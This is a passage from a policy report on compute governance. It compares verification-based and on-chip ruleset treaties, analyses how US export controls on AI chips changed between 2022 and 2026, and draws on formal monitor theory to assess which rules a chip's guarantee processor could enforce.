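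A ratchet would not suit MIRI's caps, which may have to fall as training methods improve. Aarne and Petrie suggest a ratchet for use just after a serious AI accident. Governments could start by banning all computations above a moderate size and then sign exceptions as they learned which ones were safe.

### Verify or enforce?

A treaty can use these chips in two ways. In a verification-based agreement, chips provide evidence that each state is following the rules, and states respond to violations by other means, probably including abandoning the rules. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and no state can change the rules alone.

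Aarne and Petrie see several attractions in a ruleset. A state could not leave overnight, though it could gradually build a stock of chips without the mechanism. States that had fallen behind in AI would keep some say over its use, which might make them less inclined to use military force while they still had an advantage. In theory, governments could let the chips circulate with little tracking, but in practice they would need inspections to catch tampering.

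They also admit that enforcing a ruleset entirely on the chip would essentially require a program that could determine, from technical information alone, whether any computation was dangerous. They doubt that this is fully feasible, because harm often depends on what people do with a result, and because the rules would have to cover technology that even its developers did not fully understand. As a compromise, they propose that chips enforce an outright ban on some training and that states share verified safety-test results for other powerful models. MIRI's FLOP limits similarly don't require judging whether an individual computation is dangerous.

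#### Why verification may be more stable

Aarne and Petrie prefer verification mainly because it lets other states respond when one cheats. If a state breaks a verification-based agreement and others notice, they can immediately do the same with their own unrestricted chips. Under a ruleset, a state that had secretly found a way round the mechanism could use its chips freely while its rivals' chips were still restricted, and it could refuse to sign any update that lifted those restrictions.

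They illustrate the point with a model of two rival states. Keeping to the agreement is worth 1 to each. Winning an AI race is worth $W$, and losing is worth 0, as is a catastrophe, which happens with probability $r$ if there is a race. If the state that cheats first wins with probability $p$, cheating does not pay as long as

$$W(1-r)p < 1$$

With $W = 1.5$ and $r = 0.1$, the agreement holds if $p$ is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie argue that quick detection would keep $p$ fairly close to 0.5, which makes cheating worth about 0.68. If a hidden flaw in the chips raised $p$ to 0.9, cheating would be worth about 1.2 and the agreement would fail.

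The result depends on assumptions that nobody can measure. If winning were worth 2, $p$ would have to stay below 0.56. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose than face a catastrophe, which makes racing more attractive. If losing were worth 0.5, for example, the limit on $p$ would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. They also claim that no lead is tempting once $r$ exceeds $1/W$, but the condition above gives $1 - 1/W$, or one-third instead of two-thirds when $W = 1.5$.

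One weakness of verification is that both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed they could immediately start the most dangerous kinds of training. In the model this makes the agreement more stable, because a higher $r$ deters cheating, but that stability would not help if the agreement failed anyway. A ruleset would be safer if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, but in April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find such an advantage particularly plausible.

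#### Who can switch off the chips

MIRI's draft relies mostly on verification. Inspectors, sensors and declared workloads provide the evidence, and states respond with measures from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a rogue project. But Article VII also lists remote deactivation, which would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance.

The design of that switch would determine who could have chips disabled. The Council can act only by consensus, so if disabling chips required a signed order from it, China and the United States could each veto orders against their own chips. If chips instead needed regular licences signed by both members, either country could stop the other's chips just by not signing. The chip would run almost the same check in both cases, using two keys and requiring two signatures.

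Withholding licences, as a regulator would for smuggled chips, would also help with what Aarne and Petrie call the missing chips problem, in which a government claims to have lost thousands of chips that it has moved to a secret site. Licences for those chips could be withheld whether or not the other parties believed the claim.

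## When rules are revised, do their numbers change or their structure?

BIS has revised US controls on AI chips repeatedly since October 2022, which provides a record of changes to study that draft treaties lack. If BIS mostly changed numbers, chips with adjustable values could have enforced the revised rules, but if it mostly added new tests, designers would have more reason to let chips accept new code.

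### What BIS changed

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if it met two conditions. The chip had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, not counting its working memory. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length of its numbers in bits, also had to be at least 4,800. Exporters did not have to measure either figure. They used the highest value the manufacturer claimed "in a manual or brochure".

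A year later, BIS (2023) replaced the second measure with TPP, because commenters had complained that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation". The limit stayed at 4,800. BIS also added performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), this was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of 16,000 and 800 mm² of silicon has a density of 20. If a designer cut it into quarters, each would have a TPP of 4,000, but its density would still be 20.

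Accounts differ on whether the 2023 rule kept link speed as a measure. BIS said in a reply to a commenter that it was keeping it, but Mondaq's summary and another Mondaq piece, *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023), both report that BIS removed it. The summaries are probably right, since they describe the new entry in the control list itself. The same rule extended the controls to more than 40 countries, and to companies anywhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country.

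In 2024 BIS extended its rules further along the supply chain. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* allowed officials to approve trusted data centres in advance. In December, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, to the controls. US hardware controls had focused on processors until then, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

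The December rule also covers software keys that unlock hardware or renew permission to use it, and generally controls them like software for that hardware. On a plain reading, this could include the signed licences that would keep a chip running, so an issuer in the United States might need an export licence, or an exemption, to renew the licence of a chip abroad.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was much broader and would have required export licences worldwide. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) reports about 120 countries with caps on chip imports and 18 exempt allies. According to JD Supra, buyers using one exemption had to tell BIS when they reached their annual TPP limit, and BIS wanted notice before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, which is 200 of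 the example chips. The rule also controlled the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish them.

The trade group SIA (2025) objected that the rule covered a vast range of mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". Companies had 120 days to comply, according to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that in May 2025, as that period ended, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026.

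A separate BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025), made chip factories responsible for vetting new customers.

The next change came by private notice. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed an export licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and that the requirement covered any chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below the 2023 limits. The 2022 rule had already given BIS a similar power to require licences by notice for exports to supercomputers and chip factories. Officials can give that notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days.

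The rule of 15 January 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), loosened the controls. BIS had presumed that it would refuse applications to send advanced chips to China. It now considers them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies. The conditions include:

- Total exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to US customers.
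- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment.
- The exporter must list any remote users in eight named countries, or with parent companies there.
- Buyers who rent out the chips must not pass on models trained on them to anyone whom the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.

In November 2026 BIS turned to the computing that foreign data centres rent out, as described earlier.

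### Sorting the changes

The table sorts the main changes since October 2022 by whether BIS set a new value for an existing variable, added a variable, or brought in a new kind of actor or activity. This classification is the report's own interpretation, not one BIS uses. The last column gives the answer for a chip sold just before each change.

| Date | Change | Kind | Could an earlier chip have measured it? |
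|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Link-speed test dropped | New value (a limit of zero) | Nothing to measure |
| Oct 2023 | More destination countries | New value (longer list) | Roughly, with a location check |
| Oct 2023 | TPP replaces older speed measure | New definition | No need; the maker calculates it |
| Oct 2023 | Performance density | New variable | No; the maker knows the area |
| Oct 2023 | Headquarters of ultimate parent | New variable | No |
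| Oct 2024 | Pre-approved data centres | New actor | No; BIS decides |
| Dec 2024 | High-bandwidth memory sold separately | New variable | No; the memory is not yet in a working chip |
| Dec 2024 | Keys that unlock or renew hardware | New activity | No |
| Jan 2025 | TPP quotas | New variable | No; the total covers many sales |
| Jan 2025 | Weights of advanced closed models | New activity | Partly |
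| Jan 2025 | Factories vet new customers | New actor | No; the chip does not exist yet |
| Apr 2025 | Memory bandwidth, by private notice | New variable | No need; the maker publishes it |
| Jan 2026 | TPP below 21,000 | New value | No need; the maker publishes it |
| Jan 2026 | Total memory bandwidth, as a published limit | New variable | No need; the maker publishes it |
| Jan 2026 | Exports capped at half of US sales | New variable | No |
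| Jan 2026 | Laboratory tests | New actor | No |
| Nov 2026 | Computing rented to covered companies | New activity | Partly |

Only three of the 17 changes are new values. Splitting the rules differently would change the total, but BIS would probably still have changed the structure of its controls more often than the numbers. A chip that stored the 2022 rule as a set of adjustable values would have been out of date within a year.

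### Would new code have helped?

New code would have helped with few of these changes. The rules on performance density and memory bandwidth depended on properties of the chip's design. Performance density depends on the area of the silicon, which a chip cannot measure. The H100 can count memory accesses, but the count shows how much traffic the memory carried, not the maximum it could carry. An update could have added a test that ran the memory at full speed, but this was unnecessary because manufacturers publish the bandwidth and a regulator can look it up by model number.

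Code on a chip could not check the facts about companies and sales. Suppose an exporter has shipped 400,000 chips of one model to US customers. The January 2026 rule would let it send 200,000 to China, and that limit would rise with US sales. A chip has no access to the sales ledger, but a licence issuer with access could refuse to activate the 200,001st chip sent to China. Each chip would run the same licence check as before.

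The control on model weights is the best case for programmable logic. It applied to closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, which the log described earlier could count. If chips sold in 2024 had contained a guarantee processor on the path of all their data, an update could have added the log after BIS published the rule. The update could also have made chips encrypt finished models so that only approved chips could read them. On chips without such a processor, the same update would have had no access to the data. It also could not have protected a model that a developer had already saved unencrypted on an ordinary disk.

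The November 2026 rule is a weaker case. A chip with fixed logic could apply the data-centre passes described earlier, but only if its designer had included a field for the customer's key.

### Value updates and code updates

As noted earlier, Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing stored values within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than replacing the whole system. With seven parties, for example, the numbers might be four and six:

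```
when an update U arrives:
    needed = 6
    if U changes only stored values, and each is within its range:
        needed = 4
    if valid_signatures(U, issuer_keys) >= needed
       and U.number > last_update:
        install U
        last_update = U.number
```

Changing the ranges or either of the two vote counts must require six signatures. Otherwise four parties could widen a range and then use the extra room. Petrie and Aarne allow updates that change who may approve later updates, so the six-signature requirement has to cover the approval rules as well.

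If the parties all trust one another's motives, the lower bar carries little risk. If they don't, the range has to be narrow enough to limit the harm that four of them could do, and then it may be too narrow to be useful. The US record shows how hard it would be to choose a range. If the parties had agreed in 2022 to let the TPP limit vary between half and double its value of 4,800, the highest permitted figure would have been 9,600. In January 2026 BIS chose a figure of 21,000, more than four times the original, although it governs how officials review applications and did not replace the old limit.

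If chips had stored the whole US rule and BIS had needed other parties' signatures for each change, the parties would have used the value route at most three times in four years. They would have needed the code route about twice, because new code could have helped only with model weights and rented computing. The issuer could have applied the other 12 changes by changing its own grounds for signing licences.

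One of the two code updates would have implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. Officials stopped work on the rule by issuing an instruction 18 months before its formal repeal, but chips running its code would have kept enforcing it until they received another update. If removing the code required six of seven signatures, any two parties could have kept the abandoned rule in force on everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Updates that expire would limit this problem. Requiring fewer signatures to remove code than to add it would also help, but it would make it easier to remove a check that was still needed.

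Updates also matter less where chips only report. Petrie and Aarne note that owners could then install updates voluntarily, because each attestation would identify the guarantees it covered. Where licences make updates compulsory, Petrie and Aarne suggest that data centres cut off from the internet could receive licences through data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction, so no data could leave.

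### Are export controls a fair test?

Most of the changes in the table were to rules about which goods a company could sell and to whom. A chip has nothing to enforce at the point of sale, and regulators may revise rules on use quite differently. This is a serious objection to relying on the table, because it excludes most of the sample.

The few remaining rules are US rules about use. The 2022 rule required an export licence for items bound for a Chinese supercomputer, which it defined as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres, or roughly a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high). Chips in a cluster could add up their speeds, but they could not measure the space they occupied. The control on model weights came next, followed by the January 2026 conditions on renting and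 the November 2026 limit on data centres. Each of these three later rules covered a different activity rather than changing a number in an earlier rule, and two of them depended on who was using the chips.

Four rules are too few to show whether revisions usually change numbers or structure. Caps on training compute might follow a different pattern, because regulators would have to keep lowering them as training methods improved. But the EU's threshold has stayed at $10^{25}$ FLOP, while the Commission's 2025 guidelines changed the definition by spelling out which work counts towards it. A chip's log cannot record everything needed to apply that definition.

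### Could designers have planned ahead?

A designer with foresight might have included more variables from the start. For figures on a data sheet, this is mostly right. By January 2026 BIS wanted five of them from exporters: TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip, and peak power. A manufacturer could store these and others, such as density, on the chip in a signed certificate. One fixed check could then apply many different rules:

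```
controlled = false
for each row in limits:
    if every rating of this chip is at or above the row's limit for it:
        controlled = true
```

A regulator can add rows to the table without changing the code. Setting a limit to zero makes the row ignore that rating. The October 2022 rule needs one row, with limits on speed and links. The 2023 rule needs at least two, because a chip can be covered because of its TPP or its density. For the January 2026 rule, a regulator would sign a table with one row for a TPP of 21,000 and another for a memory bandwidth of 6,500, which would identify the chips that remain under the presumption of refusal.

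Choosing the ratings in advance is harder than it looks in hindsight. In 2022 BIS expressly left memory out of its measure of a chip's connections, but two and a half years later it used memory bandwidth to stop sales of the H20. A designer who had copied only the variables in the law would have left out memory bandwidth. Copying the whole data sheet would have included it.

Nobody in 2022 could have listed every institution whose statement a later rule might require. The designer could instead have left blank slots, each able to hold a public key and require a current statement signed with the matching private key. A chip with a spare slot could then have required a testing laboratory's certificate to start in 2026, even though such laboratories had no role when the chip was made. BIS may withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason, which would mean replacing one key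 on the chip.

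## Does any of these rules need a general-purpose program on the chip?

Spare key slots and a table of limits would let a chip apply some rules devised after it left the factory, without new code. Petrie and Aarne go further and ask for a guarantee processor that can run general-purpose logic. "General-purpose" can mean three things, and a chip can have any one of these properties without the others.

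"General-purpose" can mean three things. The first is unbounded computation, or Turing completeness, which a programming language has if it can express any calculation a computer can perform, including loops with no limit on how long they run. The second is the ability to load new logic after manufacture. A processor with updatable firmware has this, and so does an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a new configuration. Petrie and Aarne suggest FPGAs for some or all of the guarantee logic, partly because outsiders can audit the configuration. The third is enough speed and memory to run a large classifier.

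A small processor with updatable firmware could load any check a regulator wrote, but it would run a large classifier far too slowly. A circuit built around one frozen classifier would be fast enough, but regulators could not add a new rule to it.

AI chips already contain small general-purpose processors. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 on each chip, for jobs such as security and communication with the host computer. Chips will therefore be able to run a program anyway, so the question is whether enforcing a rule requires one.

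| Rule | Unbounded computation | New logic after sale | Power for a large classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | No | No | No |
| Location limit | No | No | No |
| Cluster-size limit | No | No | No |
| Cap on all compute in the log | No | No | No |
| Cap on training compute as the EU defines it | No | Yes, unless people judge the exemptions | Possibly |
| Only approved models or programs | No | No | No |
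| Ban on a training method, with free choice of code | No | Yes | Probably |

None of these rules needs unbounded computation, because the chip must finish each check before it acts. Updating the chip's logic matters where owners can write any code and the chip has to detect what that code is doing, because training methods change.

### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have studied which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, if a run $\sigma$ breaks the rule $P$, then some opening part of it, the first $i$ steps, has already broken the rule, whatever steps $\tau$ follow:

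$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \tau:\ \neg P(\sigma_{\le i}\,\tau)$$

"This chip never performs more than $10^{21}$ operations" is a safety property, because a violation happens at one particular operation and nothing the chip does later can undo it. The guarantee processor enforces the rule by blocking that operation.

A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens. Any finite run can still go on to satisfy it:

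$$\forall \text{ finite } \sigma\; \exists \tau:\ P(\sigma\tau)$$

"The owner eventually tests every model it trains" is a liveness property. However long the owner has delayed a test, it could still run the test later, so a monitor can never detect a violation.

Some safety properties need memory that grows without limit, but Schneider expected practical security rules to need only modest amounts. That holds for the rules here. A 70-bit counter is enough for the cap of $10^{21}$ operations, and a designer can fix a maximum size in advance even for the compute log.

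Separate monitors also combine easily. If one enforces a licence, another a location limit and a third a compute cap, the chip enforces all three rules. Schneider notes that this lets designers split a complex policy into simple parts. A chip that enforces several rules therefore doesn't need one program that handles them all.

#### Deadlines

A deadline turns the duty to test into a safety property, but a chip still cannot enforce it. If the owner must test a model within 30 days, the breach happens when day 30 ends. Halting the chip on day 29 would not get the model tested.

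In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues separate the actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every breach occurs at an action it can prevent. For example, it can enforce a ban on logging in for three ticks after a failed login, because it can refuse the login. But it cannot enforce a requirement to answer every request within three ticks, because it cannot stop the clock from passing the deadline.

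This lets a regulator rewrite the duty as a permission that expires. Each finished model would carry a signed 30-day pass, and chips would not load a model with an expired pass unless it came with a test certificate. The breach would then be loading the model, which a chip can block. Further training would have to keep the original date, or a developer could renew the pass forever by training for one more step. Schneider points out that the deadline could also be measured in program steps instead of seconds. For example, the owner might have to test the model before the chips perform another $10^{20}$ operations, a limit the chips can enforce by stopping their own operations.

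Both versions are weaker than the duty. An owner who stores the model without running it never has to test it. The pass also has no effect on chips without a guarantee processor.

### Monitors that hold actions back

A chip can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress a program's actions, release them later, or insert actions of their own. These monitors can enforce every safety property that a halting monitor can, and some liveness properties, such as a rule that any program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. To enforce that rule, the monitor holds back all the program's actions until the audit takes place, while letting the program carry on as if they had taken effect.

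Dalrymple proposes something similar for AI chips. Above some compute threshold, the chips would encrypt a model's parameters during training and let the owner extract them only after the model passed its evaluations. The chips could also run an automated attacker against the model themselves, which amounts to inserting an action. The owner can still avoid the test by abandoning the model, but then nobody can use it.

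Holding back an output works only if nothing outside is waiting for it. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. A chip could hold back a model's parameters for a month but not a chatbot's answers. A monitor also cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it lacks, so a chip cannot produce an outside tester's certificate.

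### When more computing does not help

A check can fail because the chip cannot observe the relevant event, or because it lacks the computing power to interpret what it observes. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider separate these causes in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) and point out that no enforcement mechanism will work in the first case. A larger program might recognise disguised training from the operations on the chip, but it would not help determine who owns the customer, which the chip cannot observe.

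A monitor can also miss events. Schneider gives the example of a ban on sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce it only by covering every way to send a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Data can leave an AI chip over NVLink or PCIe, or through the readings the chip reports about its own condition. If the designer forgets one of these routes, the check will have a gap even if its logic is correct.

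Hamlen and colleagues also show that a check made entirely before a program runs can enforce only properties that an algorithm can always decide. Rice's theorem therefore limits such a check no matter how powerful the checker is.

### Rules about information

Some rules concern several possible runs at once. Suppose that nothing a cluster exports may reveal the contents of a restricted file. Whether an exported model reveals the file depends on how the model would have turned out if the file had been different, and a single run can't show this. Clarkson and Schneider called such rules hyperproperties. Their examples include secure information flow and service agreements, which may promise an average response time. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys later methods for specifying and monitoring hyperproperties. A checker could in principle train the model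 twice, with different versions of the file, and compare the results. That would double the computation, and a match would show only that those two versions gave the same result.

A halting monitor cannot enforce the exact rule, but it can enforce a stricter one that implies it. The chip marks itself once restricted data arrives, and marked chips export nothing:

```
when restricted data arrives, or data from a marked chip:
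    marked = true
when data is about to leave the cluster:
    if marked and there is no signed release for this data:    refuse
when the chip restarts with its memory erased:
    marked = false
```

This takes one bit of state, a signed list of restricted files' hashes, and the public keys of whoever may sign releases. The rule errs heavily towards blocking exports. If a chip multiplied every restricted number by zero, the result would reveal nothing, but the chip would still block its export. In a training run where 100,000 chips combine their results after every step, one chip that read one restricted file would mark the whole cluster within a step. People would then have to examine each finished model and sign a release. The compute log also errs towards blocking.

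The check also misses a restricted file that someone has slightly altered, since its new hash would not be on the list. To be safe, the chips would have to treat all unlisted data as restricted.

### The case for general-purpose logic

Supporters of programmable logic mainly argue that it may be needed for rules nobody can yet foresee. The US record gives this argument limited support, since new code on a chip could have helped with only about two of 17 changes. A treaty that restricted training methods might need programmable logic more.

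Privacy is a stronger argument. If the guarantee processor can evaluate the evidence itself, the developer does not have to show its code or data to anyone.

A program on the chip also makes the owner less dependent on an issuer, which can refuse a licence without giving a reason. If the program is published, the same rules apply to every owner, and owners can see in advance what it will block. Dalrymple wants the rules that limit a chip's use to be public, with no secret way to shut down a company's chips.

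Dalrymple also wants governments to be able to update policies about every ten minutes, so that they could respond to an AI disaster. At that rate, one signed ruleset for all chips would need 144 signatures a day, while separate licences for 100,000 chips would need about 167 a second. This is an argument for shared updates but not necessarily for new code, because an emergency ruleset could consist of a lower cap.

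### The case for fixed checks

A fixed check has a smaller trusted computing base, and a rival state needs to audit it only once. Aarne and Petrie take seriously the concern that a design might contain a deliberate flaw, and mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. One remedy is for experts from every side to review the design and ask for a justification of each choice. This is easier for a ten-line comparison because it involves few design choices.

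Another remedy is duplication. Each bloc would build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie think duplication would be tolerable if it raised the overhead from, say, 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. It suits signature checks and counters, because every correct processor gives the same answer for these tasks. Two versions of a classifier might round numbers differently and lock the chip of an owner who had done nothing wrong. Both blocs would also have to build and review every new program.

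Dalrymple would reply that size is not decisive. By Dalrymple's account, HACMS, a project run by the US military research agency DARPA between 2013 and 2017, showed that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs by using formal verification, a mathematical proof that code does what its specification says. Dalrymple expects AI to make such proofs much less work. This is a good answer for an ordinary program, such as one that adds up a compute log, but a weak one for a classifier, because no one can write an exact specification of "looks like reinforcement learning" to check the code against.

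### Rules written as tables

Automata are a middle option between stored values and arbitrary code. Schneider describes monitors as automata, each with a list of states and a table of permitted moves between them. The ban on sending messages after reading a file has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the table contains no move for sending a message from the second state. The monitor stops the program if the program tries a move that is not in the table.

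A chip could have a fixed circuit that looks up moves in whatever table the regulator signs. The regulator could then change the rule by signing a new table, without the chip running any new code. Separate counters could signal events such as "cap reached" or "licence expired", which would keep the table small. Every lookup takes a known time, so the check always finishes.

Rival states could also analyse the tables before signing them. Basin and colleagues show that a procedure can decide whether a chip could enforce a rule of this kind and can build the monitor from the rule, though the computation may grow very quickly with the rule's size. They prove that no such procedure exists for rules in a somewhat richer language that can describe nested brackets.

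The parties could also check promises about future rules, such as an agreement that updates may only make the rules more permissive. If each event leads to at most one next state, a program can compare the old and new tables by following both at once. Two tables of 1,000 states each have at most a million pairs of states to check, whereas no general check exists for arbitrary code. However, a table can refer only to events that the designer built the chip to report, so it could not recognise a new training method.

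### Two ways to avoid on-chip programs

A regulator can let an outside issuer decide whether a rule has been met. Auditors examine logs, code or data, and the chip only has to check for a valid signature from the issuer to keep running. This works for any rule that people can judge, including rules that depend on facts no chip can observe, such as ownership.

The developer gives up privacy because the auditors see the evidence. It could keep some privacy by running the auditors' software on a sealed computer at its own site. Both sides would then have to trust that computer, and the large program would still exist, but outside the chip. The owner also depends on the issuer, which may be slow, unfair or unreachable. Human judgement should be more accurate, but a refusal takes effect only at the next renewal.

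The alternative is to replace the rule with one about something simple to measure, such as a compute cap in place of a ban on dangerous models. The developer keeps its privacy and depends on the regulator only for new values of the limit. The simpler rule is less accurate, and Ligatti and colleagues provide two useful standards for judging accuracy. A mechanism is sound if it lets no forbidden run through, and transparent if it leaves permitted runs alone.

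A substitute stricter than the original rule is still sound, but it blocks some lawful work. Schneider notes the extreme case, in which a rule that forbids everything enforces any ban. Many substitutes are neither sound nor transparent, meaning they allow some violations and block some lawful work. A compute cap is one example, because training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is.

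### One rule in three designs

Dalrymple suggests requiring evaluations for large computations that train on biological sequences. A simpler version of the rule would bar any model trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP from training on DNA or protein sequences. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 100 billion parameters on $10^{13}$ tokens of text, which would take about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. In every design, the compute log records when the run reaches the threshold.

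A classifier with 1 billion parameters could run on the chip and read all the data entering the cluster. At two operations per parameter per token, it would need $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 1/300 of the training run's compute. A guarantee processor with 1/192 of the accelerator's computing power could do this as the run proceeds, using about two-thirds of its capacity. A language model as large as the one being trained would need a third as much compute as the training run, so it would have to run on other AI chips.

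False alarms need not do much harm. If each document is 1,000 tokens long, the data contains 10 billion documents, and a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a million would flag 10,000. A monitor that can suppress actions could drop those documents instead of halting the run, and the model would hardly change.

Disguise is a bigger problem, because a developer could replace the letters of a DNA sequence with ordinary words, and the regulator would then have to send out a new classifier. This design therefore needs both new logic and computing power, but not unbounded computation.

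Auditors act as an outside issuer by inspecting the training data at the developer's site and signing a hash of each file. At four bytes a token, the data fills 40 TB, or 40,000 files of 1 GB, but the signed list of hashes takes up only 1.3 MB. Above the threshold, the chips train only if every file loaded so far is on the list.

The auditors cannot read every document, but they can read a random sample. If one document in 10,000 contained a sequence, a sample of 30,000 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and would take 500 hours to read at a minute per document. The auditors can also ask why some documents look like nonsense, which a classifier cannot do. The drawbacks are that outsiders see data the developer may regard as a trade secret, and every new file has to wait for a signature.

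A simpler rule would cap every training run at $10^{24}$ FLOP. This would prevent anyone from training a larger model on biological sequences, but it would also stop the developer from training its language model, even on data with no sequences. A looser substitute would reject any document with more than 100 letters in a row without a space. This needs only a 7-bit counter, and it would catch careless developers while seldom affecting honest ones, because sequences usually come as long strings of letters and ordinary prose does not. Anyone could evade it by adding a space every 50 letters.

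| Design | What the chip needs | Who sees the data | Dependence on an issuer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the chip | Updatable classifier; about 0.3% of the run's compute | Nobody outside | Only for updates | Good until someone finds a disguise |
| Auditors sign the data | Signed list of hashes | Auditors | Every new file | Best against disguise; a sample can miss rare documents |
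| Cap for every run | Log and one stored value | Nobody outside | Only for new values | Blocks all large models |
| Limit on unbroken letters | 7-bit counter | Nobody outside | Only for new values | Stops only the careless |

A domestic regulator might reasonably choose the classifier, since companies care about their secrets and disguising forbidden work would involve staff who could report it. Between rival states, the signed list is the better choice. Petrie and Aarne warn that an adversary that doesn't mind being detected could keep altering forbidden work until it passed a classifier, and a state with a copy of the classifier could do this in private.
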